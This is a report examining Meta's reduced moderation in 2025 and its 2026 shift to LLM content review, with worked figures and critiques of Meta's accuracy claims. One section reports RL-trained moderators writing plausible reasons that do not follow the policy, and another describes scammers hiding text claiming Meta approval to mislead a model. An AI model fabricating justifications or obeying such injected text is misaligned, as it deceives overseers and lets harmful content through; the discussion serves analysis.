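Meta also audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes until it could improve them. It required the remaining systems to have more confidence before removing content, and sometimes required more than one review. It made an exception for teenagers and continued to hide bullying and some other harmful content from them without waiting for reports.

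In early 2025 CCDH warned that Meta could halt 97% of its enforcement in key areas such as hate speech and bullying. It predicted 277 million more harmful posts a year on Facebook and Instagram, according to NYU Tandon's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*. The actual cut was much smaller. CCDH later found from Meta's reports that automatic removals fell by about half, from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. Removals that began with a user's report rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million, which made up for less than 3% of the drop.

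### Fewer removals and fewer mistakes

In the first quarter of 2025, Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Spam removals fell by half, from 730 million to 366 million, and fake account removals from 1.4 billion to 1 billion. The spam and fake account totals are weaker evidence about the new policy because they depend heavily on how many spam posts and fake accounts people create. Fake account removals fell to 687 million in the second quarter and returned to about 1.1 billion by the end of the year.

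Social Media Today reported that by the third quarter, Meta's proactive detection of bullying had dropped by 20%, and its detection of hateful conduct had also declined.

Meta presented the year as a success because it made fewer mistakes. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been wrong, excluding action against large spam attacks. By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States. In August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% "on a weekly basis". Users also appealed fewer removals, and Meta restored fewer posts.

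Engadget noted that Meta had not explained how it calculated the first of these reductions. If Meta counted mistakes, as the weekly comparison suggests, it could have reduced them just by removing less content. Suppose a company removes 1,000 posts a week, 160 of them wrongly, a rate within the range Meta gave for December 2024.

| | Posts removed | Precision | Mistakes | Violations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
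| At the start | 1,000 | 84% | 160 | 840 |
| Half as many removals | 500 | 84% | 80 | 420 |
| A quarter as many removals | 250 | 84% | 40 | 210 |
| Fewer removals, somewhat better judgement | 400 | 90% | 40 | 360 |
| As many removals, much better judgement | 1,000 | 96% | 40 | 960 |

If the company removes half as many posts and is wrong about the same share of them, it makes half as many mistakes but also leaves up 420 violations it would previously have removed. The last three rows all show a 75% cut in mistakes, but the number of violations removed ranges from 210 to 960. Meta's percentage alone is not enough to tell which row is closest to what happened.

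Other figures suggest that Meta removed less and judged somewhat better. Removals fell sharply, and Meta's first worldwide precision figures, for the third quarter of 2025, implied that about one removal in ten was still wrong. That is at the better end of the December 2024 range but far from the 96% in the last row. The comparison is rough because the 75% reduction applies only to the United States.

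SMEX, a digital rights group, made a similar argument, calling the fall in mistakes a by-product of less proactive enforcement. This is a little unfair to Meta, because switching off the least accurate systems first should raise precision, and people whose harmless posts stay up benefit whatever the reason. But the 2025 figures are poor evidence that Meta's software had become much better at telling harmless posts from harmful ones.

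### Whether users saw more abuse

Meta's main defence was that prevalence had hardly changed. In the first quarter of 2025, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. That is only two or three more views in every 10,000, but a relative increase of roughly 30% to 50%. Meta attributed this rise partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. Graphic content increased again in the second quarter, which Meta attributed entirely to those efforts, and the company took further steps to limit it.

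Some free-speech advocates thought the changes were worth such drawbacks. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) noted that the changes closely matched its own recommendations. Inserra (2025) called them "praiseworthy" in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*. EFF, a digital rights organisation, was encouraged that Meta had admitted its automated systems made mistakes, and mentioned reports that some of these mistakes had suppressed LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would apply the lighter restrictions uniformly, not only to contested American political topics.

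*New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) describes a survey of about 7,000 users of Meta's platforms by UltraViolet, All Out and GLAAD, which campaign for women's and LGBTQ+ rights. 72% of respondents said they saw more hate against protected groups, and more than a quarter said they had been targets themselves. The organisers recruited people by email and social media, according to The Advocate, so those who were already worried were probably more likely to take part. The survey is therefore better evidence of how these users felt than of how much abuse there was.

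In *Nearly Five-Fold Increase in Antisemitic Harassment on Facebook Directed at Jewish Members* (2025), the ADL instead counted antisemitic comments, using software to identify them among 337,763 comments collected from the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress between 1 January and 7 April 2025. It found 6.5 a day until 4 February and almost 30 a day afterwards. But comments of all kinds increased eightfold, so the antisemitic share must have fallen. The ADL thought Meta was doing less moderation of every kind. Weaker moderation can hardly explain such a large rise in mostly harmless comments, though, and a surge of interest in politics is a more likely cause.

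In the largest study, *Safety Off* (June 2026), CCDH collected nearly eight million comments on the Facebook posts of the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most followers. It used language models to find comments that probably broke Meta's current rules, and compared the six months before the changes with the six months after. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back*.

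The total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. As a share of all comments, the increase is less dramatic.

| | Comments before | Comments after | Per 10,000 before | Per 10,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
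| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Threats and hateful comments became roughly two-thirds more common as a share of all comments, while the share of bullying did not change. The fourfold increase reported in headlines therefore partly reflects busier pages. Meta may still bear some responsibility for the added activity, since it had begun recommending more political posts. The earlier period also included the 2024 presidential election, when one would expect these pages to be unusually busy.

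The study's models were only about 79% accurate in a manual check. If they were wrong equally often in both periods, the errors would not explain the increase. The lack of a comparison group is a harder problem. American politics became angrier in 2025 for reasons unrelated to Meta, and CCDH could not observe what would have happened on Facebook under the old policy.

A Meta spokesperson replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", according to WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* (2026). Meta did not comment on the abusive examples WIRED sent it, many of which disappeared from Facebook hours before the report came out.

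Both sets of figures could be right. Prevalence is an average over everything people view on Facebook, and comments on 100 politicians' pages make up a tiny part of that. A death threat that only its target reads counts as one view. Meta's average could therefore stay flat while life became considerably worse for people who receive a lot of abuse.

### The Oversight Board's response

The Oversight Board at first welcomed Meta's "renewed push for free speech", a response that critics in Tech Policy Press called an ill-considered near-endorsement. The Board was more critical in April 2025, when it decided its first 11 cases since the changes. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, it wrote that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had published nothing about any prior check of their effect on human rights.

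The Board did not oppose looser rules in general. A majority let Meta leave up two videos that misgendered transgender people, because the videos dealt with matters of public debate and were unlikely to incite violence. All members agreed that Meta should have removed three posts encouraging violence during Britain's 2024 riots. The January changes did not affect the outcome of any of the 11 cases.

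The Board's 17 recommendations included a study of how the hateful conduct rules affected LGBTQ+ people, immigrants and poorer countries, with a progress report every six months. The Board also wanted Meta to examine whether less automated detection would do more harm in countries at war or in crisis. CCDH and the ADL could not answer that question because both studied American politicians, and 95% of Meta's users live outside the United States.

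### The rules in March 2026

When Meta announced the AI systems, it wrote that "the only thing changing is the way we enforce these policies" and described the systems as building on the 2025 changes. A model that enforces the rules perfectly will therefore leave up a post calling gay people mentally ill. Someone who objects to that post is objecting to the rule, which a more accurate model would not change.

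Meta's priorities also limit what the AI looks for. Better models might find minor insults cheaply and with few mistakes, but in March 2026 Meta stressed scams and other severe violations. It did not say it would resume searching for all the violations it had left to user reports. A low proactive detection rate for bullying may therefore reflect what Meta chose to search for more than the ability of its software.

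Meta changed some rules at about the same time, but did not present this as part of the move to AI. In a report published on the day of the announcement, Meta said it would simplify its definition of "Violence Inducing Entities", a category of groups it considers dangerous. It also moved its rules on conspiracy networks linked to violence into its general policy against violence and incitement. From then on, it would remove content about QAnon, a far-right conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose left-wing movement, when the content also contained signs of a threat. The report did not list those signs.

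The 2025 rules also contain exceptions that depend on context. A post arguing that gay people should not teach is allowed only if the writer's reason is religious. A curse aimed at all men may be allowed after a break-up. Someone may call a group violent criminals if the words refer to less than half of its members. A human or AI reviewer often has to infer the writer's reasons from a sentence or two.

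## How a large language model reviews a post

An LLM can take a post and the relevant rule as input and judge whether the post breaks the rule. Meta has not published the design of the systems it is now deploying. The closest description is *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), in which Meta researchers trained models on three moderation tasks taken from the company's production data. They used small versions of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and did not say whether Meta had deployed any of the results.

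### From post to decision

In these experiments, each prompt (the input to the model) combined an instruction, the policy and the content under review, which could include images as well as text. The prompt also gave the account's name, bio, stated country, number of followers and recent posts. It divided the policy into steps for the model to work through before reaching a conclusion.

The model wrote out its reasoning, then answered true or false for each step and for the conclusion, in a fixed format that ordinary software could process. The software also recorded a score between 0 and 1, which was the probability the model assigned to the word meaning "violation" when it answered. LLMs generate text by calculating probabilities for the next word, so this score is available without asking the model how confident it is.

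A company then chooses a threshold by testing the model on posts that experts have labelled. It can also set two thresholds, so that software removes posts above the higher one, ignores posts below the lower one and sends the rest to people. The older classifiers also produced scores, so this last stage can stay the same when an LLM replaces a classifier.

### One post in both systems

Meta's hateful conduct rules ban comparing a nationality to animals, but users may repeat such a comparison to condemn it if their intent is clear. Suppose the owner of a Danish bakery finds a note on the door reading "Danes are rats. Go home." The owner posts a photo of it with the caption "Lovely welcome from the neighbours. Fourteen years we've baked your bread." Most people would recognise the sarcasm, but the caption does not explicitly condemn the note.

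In the older system, software extracts the words from the photo and passes them to a hate speech classifier. In the classifier's training data, most posts that combined a nationality with "rats" were violations, so it scores this one 0.93. If the threshold for removal is 0.90, the system removes the bakery's post.

The LLM receives the photo, the caption, the rule and the account details. It first checks whether the post contains a comparison to animals, which it does. It then checks whether the user is condemning the comparison. The caption is sarcastic and the bio describes a Danish bakery, so the model classifies the post as the owner's complaint about the note. It gives the post a score of 0.15, and the post stays up. If someone else shared the photo with the caption "Finally somebody said it", the same model might give it 0.97.

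These scores are invented. In practice the difference is less clear, because a modern classifier can also use captions and account data, and an LLM can miss sarcasm. If the bakery's bio were blank, its post might score 0.60 and go to a person.

Meta gave an example of its newer AI combining clues in this way. The system identified a website posing as a well-known sporting goods store from three clues that could each have an innocent explanation: the store's real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address.

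### When the rule changes

In January 2025 Meta stopped banning statements such as "I hate [group]." A classifier trained on examples of the old rule would have kept flagging these posts. Meta would have had to relabel examples under the new rule, retrain the classifier and test it again. If an LLM takes its rule from the prompt, an employee can edit the rule there, and the new version applies to the next post.

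Meta's Llama Guard, a family of open models for checking conversations with AI, can apply a new policy written in the prompt without retraining, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026). For example, an administrator could add a ban on all mention of cryptocurrencies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also applies a policy that the developer supplies.

Editing a rule does not guarantee that the model will apply the new version correctly. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a prompt alone cannot fully control a model's behaviour. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) warns that models may interpret policies too rigidly. Unlike a human reviewer, a model cannot ask a colleague what an unclear sentence was meant to cover, so it has to rely on the text and what it learned in training.

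Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested how much a clearer rule helps. They used 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed to express pride or friendship. At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each post. They tested four general-purpose LLMs and four moderation systems, including Llama Guard 3, and none reliably agreed with the community's judgement. Some systems accepted definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use in the prompt, but the definitions changed their explanations more than their decisions.

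If an LLM has also been trained on decisions that reviewers made before January 2025, it has learned the old rule, and the new text in the prompt has to override it. Meta can avoid this by discarding or relabelling those decisions, but that takes much of the work that a classifier would have required.

In *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu instead put the policy in a library of past cases. One model summarises a new post and preserves its most suspicious phrases. Software then finds the 16 most similar cases, and each one that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label. If none is similar enough, a person decides. Staff change the policy by relabelling cases, without changing the models.

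The researchers tested this on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, 10,000 of which had different labels after a policy change. The system outperformed prompted and retrained models under both policies, with precision of up to 86.8% and recall of up to 90.1% in individual categories. But the library held 40,000 cases, so a broad policy change could still require a lot of relabelling.

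### Moving the threshold

Suppose an LLM scores 10,000 posts, of which 200 break the rules. The table shows what would happen if software removed every post that scored at or above a single threshold.

| Threshold | Posts removed | Harmless posts removed | Violations left up | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 105 | 5 | 100 | 95% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 185 | 35 | 50 | 81% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 330 | 150 | 20 | 55% | 90% |

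With the same model, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.50 catches 80 more violations but removes 145 more harmless posts. The best threshold depends on the harm involved. A company might accept a threshold of 0.50 for threats of violence but not for mild insults.

Human review can improve on all three. If software removes posts scoring 0.95 or more and reviewers judge those from 0.50 up to 0.95, they receive 225 posts, 80 of them violations. Even if they misjudge one post in ten, the whole system removes about 20 harmless posts and leaves up 28 violations.

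The company could also save money by sending human reviewers only the posts that score from 0.80 up to 0.95. The queue would shrink from 225 posts to 80, and 30 more violations would stay up unchecked. A drop in human review requests, such as the one reported at Meta in June 2026, can therefore come from a better model, a different threshold or both.

### How far to trust the score

The middle band works only if the model's mistakes tend to get middling scores. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested this on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Meta's small open model Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B, a model of similar size, flagged 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones.

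These are small models, and larger ones should do better. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini wrongly flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 19% of harmful ones. Even those rates would be a problem on a social network, where violations are much rarer than in the benchmark. If 100 posts in 10,000 broke the rules, the model would catch about 81 and wrongly flag about 960 others. A company would need a higher threshold for flagging posts, further training or a filter that screened out most harmless posts first.

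All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the posts it scores at 0.90 are violations. For an overconfident model, the share might be only 70%. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a number chosen for each model. If that number is 2, a score of 0.99 (odds of 99 to 1) falls to 0.91 (odds of about 10 to 1).

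This reduced the models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It cannot correct wrong decisions, though, because it doesn't change how posts are ranked, so a harmless post that scored higher than a real threat still does. Sending the least certain items to people reduced every model's error rate on the rest, but by very different amounts.

Meta's researchers had a related problem with models that reason before they answer. The reasoning usually contains the conclusion before the model gives its final answer, so the score is almost always close to 0 or 1. This makes it hard to use a threshold to separate doubtful cases from clear ones.

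Liu and colleagues tried two remedies and measured both by recall at 90% precision, the share of violations a system can catch if nine in ten of its removals must be correct. The first was to run the model several times on the same post and average the scores. This raised the share by three to five percentage points, with little further gain after four runs. The second was to have the model make a first decision, answer narrower questions about the evidence and then decide again. On one task, this raised the share from 5% to 59%.

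Another approach is to train a second, simpler model to predict when the LLM is wrong. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) gave such a model the LLM's probabilities, its stated confidence and any indication in its output that it could not decide. They assumed that a human review cost about 64% as much as an undetected mistake. In a test of about 900 decisions by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, the total cost without human review was $127. Sending cases to people based on the LLM's own probabilities raised the cost to at least $132. With the trained predictor, which sent 148 cases to people, the cost was $38.

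The benefit was smaller on a set of 1,500 videos in 12 languages, and some LLMs showed none. The result also depends on the assumed costs. If a missed violation could lead to serious injury, paying for many more reviews would make sense.

The LLMs in this study could also report why they were unable to decide. One code meant evidence was missing, as it would be if the bakery's bio were blank. Another meant the rule was unclear, for example about whether sarcasm counts as condemnation. Bachar and colleagues proposed sending the first kind of case to senior reviewers and using the second to improve the rule.

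### Training a model to moderate

The most direct way to adapt an LLM is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce labels people have given. This requires many labels, and good ones take a long time to collect. At Meta, policy staff begin by labelling a few hundred examples. Expert reviewers then need about two months of training before they produce a few hundred labels a week. Getting from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months.

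In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes several attempts at each post, and software scores them. Training then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If two of four attempts are correct and score 1 point each, while the other two are wrong and score 0, the average is 0.5, so training favors the two correct attempts. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that post.

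Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a few hundred examples often matched or beat fine-tuning with tens of thousands. They then trained a model on only the 61 examples where it had given different answers when asked repeatedly. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88, compared with 0.87 for a model trained on all 677. If Meta can do this in production, it could retrain a model after a rule change with a few hundred carefully labeled examples.

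Reinforcement learning also made the model's explanations much worse. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and became almost meaningless, because the reward did not depend on them. In other runs, the model wrote plausible reasons for the expected label even when they did not follow from the policy. No tool can check an argument about hate speech the way a computer can check a program or a mathematical proof.

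The researchers therefore added rewards for explanations of a suitable length and for reasoning that another AI model or a human judged to follow the policy. On one task, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's recall rose from 58% to 71% and its precision from 43% to 54%. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, and almost half the posts the improved model flagged were still harmless. The same model scored much higher on this task in the experiment with 61 examples, perhaps because the test data differed, so the gains within each experiment are better evidence than the absolute scores.

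A written explanation helps auditors look for mistakes, and a user might prefer it to a bare notice of removal. But it may not give the real cause of the decision. Chance and Chang's finding that definitions changed the explanations more than the decisions also suggests this.

### Making it affordable

Running a large model on every post would be very expensive for a platform of Meta's size. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how TikTok's researchers tried a low-cost filter followed by a more capable model. The filter compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk examples and excludes the 97.5% that look least suspicious from further review. A seven-billion-parameter language model with added image processing examines the rest and answers yes or no, and software converts the probabilities of those two words into a score.

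On 50,000 videos that had passed the filter, the best version of this model had an F1 score of 61%, compared with 37% for a traditional classifier, and needed 2% as much labelled data. In live tests on 12 types of violation, automatic actions rose by 41% and precision by 19%. The system used 1.5% of the computing power needed to run the model on every video. However accurate the language model is, it cannot catch violations that the filter discards.

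Distillation reduces the cost by transferring some of a large model's ability to a smaller one. The large "teacher" model labels examples and writes out its reasoning, and the small "student" model learns to reproduce the labels and reasoning. In *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025), the teacher also receives the correct label, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence. This prevents many wrong answers from reaching the student, but the teacher may invent reasons for the label.

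Hu tested one distilled model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on a larger model's reasoning. It wrongly flagged 17% of harmless items, compared with 85% for the ordinary version, but missed 21% of harmful ones, compared with 8%. Its scores were also better calibrated, although Bachar and colleagues had found that step-by-step reasoning made their models overconfident. The effect of reasoning on confidence evidently depends on the model and its training, so a company has to measure it for each model.

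### What is known about Meta's system

Meta first used Google's Gemini models for moderation, but by June 2026 it had told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited by heise. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that Meta had also used Gemini for support. Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's new AI division.

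Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level reasoning, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3% (Fortune, 2026). In July, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and said it outperformed Google's latest Gemini in coding and reasoning (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). None of these tests measured moderation. Hu's results show that two models can make opposite kinds of mistakes on the same items, so Meta would have needed to repeat its tests and reset its thresholds after switching models.

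The *Financial Times* also reported that Meta trained its moderation models partly on decisions human reviewers made in appeals. These decisions are useful because someone has looked at each case a second time. But most appeals come from users whose posts Meta removed, so the appeals data contains few examples of violations Meta missed. The models would have to learn about those from other data.

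Meta says it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment and requires it to meet accuracy benchmarks. Afterwards, it tracks accuracy and watches for unexpected changes in performance. This is a sensible procedure, but outsiders cannot judge how strict it is. Meta has not disclosed:

- which model reviews which types of content, or whether Gemini still has a role
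- whether the written rules are in the prompt, in the training data or both
- how much of the account's history and the surrounding conversation the model receives
- the thresholds for removal and human review
- whether an LLM examines every post or only those that a cheaper system selects
- the accuracy benchmarks a model must meet, and the number of posts in each test
- which model produced the results Meta cites when it compares its AI with human reviewers.

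### Where LLM moderation fails

A satirical post can use the same words as the thing it mocks, and a news report may quote a threat in full. Older classifiers struggled with satire, and Meta expects LLMs to do better. They probably do on average, since they can process the caption and the quoted words together. Reclaimed slurs are still a problem. The systems that Chance and Chang tested made the most mistakes with language reclaimed in Black communities, so such systems would remove more legitimate posts from Black users than from others. Their test included GPT-4o and several small open models, all much older than the best models of late 2026.

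A model can misjudge a post because it cannot recover facts that are not in its input. An insult may be a joke between friends, and a harmless-looking photo of a house may be a threat because the recipient lives there. Giving the model more of the conversation and the account's history would help, but processing that material costs money and exposes more private information to the system.

**Errors inherited from reviewers.** Random mistakes in the training data partly cancel out because other examples contradict them, but consistent mistakes don't. If hurried reviewers usually removed posts like the bakery's, the model learns that removal is correct, and a test against the same reviewers' labels would count its mistakes as successes. Meta's use of its most experienced reviewers as the standard should reduce this risk. The model also needs new examples as language changes, but RedUSERS's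 *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) points out that Meta will have fewer new human decisions to learn from as it gives up human moderation.

A model that misunderstands the rule on sarcasm can remove similar posts everywhere within minutes, while a human reviewer with the same misunderstanding affects only the posts in that person's queue. One Meta employee made this point to *The Guardian*, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026). But Meta can correct a model once, while it might have to retrain thousands of people.

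Asking the same model to review a post again is a poor safeguard. When Hu had each model give its most likely answer, error rates barely changed between runs. Models can also choose at random among likely answers, but Lu and colleagues warn that borderline decisions then vary. Two users could then post the same thing and get different results. Neither method provides the independent second opinion that a different model or a person might give.

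Spammers and scammers have long changed spellings, invented code words and hidden text in images to avoid detection. LLMs recognise more of these tricks, but text that looks like an instruction from Meta can mislead them, as it can mislead the support assistant. For example, a scammer might add a line in tiny print to an advertisement saying that Meta has already approved it.

Users can also abuse account details. The bakery's bio helped save its post, but anyone who wanted to spread the note could write a bio claiming to be Danish. Details that are harder to fake, such as the account's age and past violations, are safer evidence. Meta's rules are public, so a determined user can also give them to an open model and rewrite a post until that model approves it. Meta's model may judge the post differently, but the user can learn from each removal and try again.

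## Meta's tests of AI against human reviewers

Meta supported its March 2026 announcement with results from what it called "early tests". It gave figures for login scams, celebrity impersonation and sexual solicitation, and described one account takeover that its AI had stopped. It also credited the AI that spotted the fake sporting goods store with a 7% fall in views of advertisements containing scams and other serious violations. Meta described each result in a sentence or two and gave no sample sizes, dates or methods.

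### Login scams

Meta said one system was finding and stopping 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving away their login details, and that no review team had caught these before. By comparison, Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, or about 435,000 a day. However, an advertisement is not the same as an "attempt", a word Meta did not define.

The 5,000 are attempts that the AI caught and people missed. Meta did not say how many attempts people caught and the AI missed. Suppose review teams catch 20,000 attempts a day and the AI catches 15,000, including 5,000 that the teams miss. Meta's statement would be true, but the AI would miss 10,000 attempts that the teams catch. Using both would stop 25,000 attempts a day, while using the AI alone would stop 15,000. The result is therefore a good reason to add AI to the existing teams but a weak reason to replace them.

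Meta may also have had no team looking for this kind of scam, in which case the AI extended the range of scams Meta checked for but was not necessarily better than human reviewers at recognising them. Meta did not report how many harmless messages or accounts the system blocked, or whether fewer people lost their passwords.

### Celebrity impersonation

Meta described the impersonation result differently on its two pages from 19 March. In the main announcement, it wrote that AI "helped" to reduce user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. On the companion page, it wrote that AI had reduced reports of "high-profile impersonation" by 80%, which attributes the whole reduction to AI and seems to cover more people. The system considers an account's profile details and posting patterns as well as its name.

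This is the only March result based on what users did, so it does not depend on Meta's judgement of which accounts were fake. An 80% fall is also hard to dismiss. But the figure compares reports before and after, not AI with reviewers, and reports can fall for several reasons. Impersonators may have moved on to less famous people, whom the figure leaves out. If Meta chose the celebrities because they had recently had unusually many impersonators, some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

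User reports also don't capture wrongful removals. A system that deleted every account with a celebrity's name would reduce reports of impersonation, but it would also remove fan pages, parodies and people who share the name. The test Meta reported in December 2025 did compare AI with people on this task, but Meta gave no figures for it.

### Sexual solicitation

Meta said its AI caught twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation content as its review teams, with an error rate more than 60% lower. This is the most informative of the four results because it covers both violations found and mistakes made.

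Suppose the reviewers remove 100 posts and 20 of those removals are wrong. They have found 80 violations, with a mistake rate of 20%. The AI finds twice as many violations, 160, and its mistake rate is 60% lower, at 8%. It therefore removes about 174 posts, of which about 14 are harmless. Fewer users lose a legitimate post, even though the AI removes many more posts. If Meta measured mistakes as a share of removals, this is a large improvement.

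Recall is still unknown because it depends on the total number of violations. It would have risen from 40% to 80% if there were 200 violations, but from 4% to 8% if there were 2,000, in which case the AI would have left up 1,840 of them.

It also matters whether the AI and the reviewers judged the same posts. If they did, the reviewers must have missed at least half of the violations, since the AI found twice as many. That is believable for solicitation, where people often use code words and emoji, but it means the AI was compared with reviewers who performed poorly. If the AI instead examined more posts, some of its advantage came from volume, which is a real benefit but a different one from judging each post better. For example, an AI that examined three times as many similar posts and found twice as many violations would have missed a larger share of them than the reviewers did.

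### The account takeover

In Meta's example of a prevented takeover, someone logged in to an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Meta wrote that these changes look harmless "in isolation" to a human reviewer, but that its AI identified the combination as a threat.

This shows that the system can work, but not how often it does. Real owners also travel, change their passwords and update their profiles. If 100,000 accounts showed this pattern and 5,000 of them had been hijacked, locking all 100,000 would stop the 5,000 takeovers but also lock out 95,000 real owners. Meta did not say what share of takeovers the AI catches or what share of its alarms are false.

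The comparison with a human reviewer is also unfair, because a person who saw all three changes together would probably be suspicious too. An ordinary program could look for the combination without a language model. Meta has not said whether the new system was monitoring the Instagram accounts that intruders hijacked in April and May.

### 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations

By June 2026 Meta had found more generally that its LLMs made 13% fewer errors than people on average and detected 10% more violations, according to *Financial Times* reporting summarised by heise. The Decoder said the tests had been run since March. In November Meta gave *The Guardian* the same two figures as "the latest tests", in a statement that Harrison Dupré quoted.

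Meta had meanwhile told its staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark. It seems more likely that Meta was repeating the June figures than that two different models produced the same averages. If so, the figures may come from a model that Meta has since stopped using.

The figures mean different things for users depending on how Meta counted mistakes. If reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly, an AI that finds 10% more violations would correctly remove 990.

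| | Correct removals | Wrongful removals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| AI, if the number of wrongful removals falls by 13% | 990 | 87 | 92% |
| AI, if the share of removals that are wrong falls by 13% | 990 | 94 | 91% |
| AI, if wrongful removals and missed violations together fall by 13% | 990 | 138 | 88% |

In the third row, the mistake rate falls from 10% to 8.7%, but the number of wrongful removals falls by only about 6% because the AI removes more posts.

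The last row is based on an assumed total of 1,200 violations. The reviewers made 400 mistakes, missing 300 violations and removing 100 harmless posts. A 13% reduction leaves 348 mistakes. The AI misses 210 violations, so the other 138 mistakes must be wrongful removals, compared with the reviewers' 100. Meta mentioned mistakes and violations found separately, which suggests that it did not combine them like this, but its statement does not rule out that reading.

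On either of the more natural readings, the AI is somewhat better than the reviewers, but about one in twelve of its removals is still wrong. A gain of this size is worth having on platforms as large as Meta's, but it is small enough that the number of test cases matters. If Meta had checked 1,000 removals by people and 1,000 by AI, a difference between 10% and 8.7% could easily be chance, since the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points either way. With 10,000 of each, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. Meta can afford a test of that size, but it has not disclosed how many cases it used.

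The AI that found 100% more solicitation in the March results found only 10% more violations overall. If Meta had tested ten types of violation and weighted them equally, a 100% improvement in solicitation and a 10% average would mean that the other nine types showed no improvement on average. The real tests may have used other weights, and may not have included solicitation. Still, the examples Meta chose for its announcement were evidently far better than its typical result.

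### The reviewers and the correct answers

Meta calls the people in its comparisons "our review teams", "people" and "humans", which could mean contractors working quickly through a queue or specialists with time to investigate each case. Contractors are a reasonable standard for Meta's purposes, because they are the people it plans to replace. But an AI that beats them by 13% may still do worse than a specialist on a difficult post.

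Before deployment, Meta compares an AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers' decisions count as the correct answers, the AI cannot be more accurate than they are, because every disagreement counts as the AI's mistake. In that case, the "humans" who made more mistakes than the AI must have been a different group, presumably ordinary reviewers. If somebody else decided which answers were correct, Meta has not said who.

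The human labels used as correct answers can also change with training and review procedures. In late 2025 the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and a new review process, which affected how people labelled the samples. A 13% difference in mistakes is small by comparison, and a change in training halfway through a test could create or erase it.

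Meta also said in March that it would begin using AI to help measure prevalence. It has not said that it labels its test cases with models similar to the one being tested. If it did, both models might misclassify the same post in the same way, and the error would not appear in the results. Human labellers may also be inclined to agree with the AI if they can see its decision and a fluent explanation for it.

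A fair test also needs to give the AI and human reviewers the same posts. Suppose people misjudge 5% of easy posts and 20% of hard ones, while an AI misjudges 6% and 25%. If the AI reviews 900 easy posts and 100 hard ones, and people review 100 easy ones and 900 hard ones, the AI makes 79 mistakes and people make 185. The AI appears more accurate even though it is worse at judging both kinds of post. This problem will grow as Meta carries out its plan to give AI the repetitive work and leave the most complex decisions to people. To compare them later, Meta would have to keep sending the same random sample of posts to both.

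### What an average can hide

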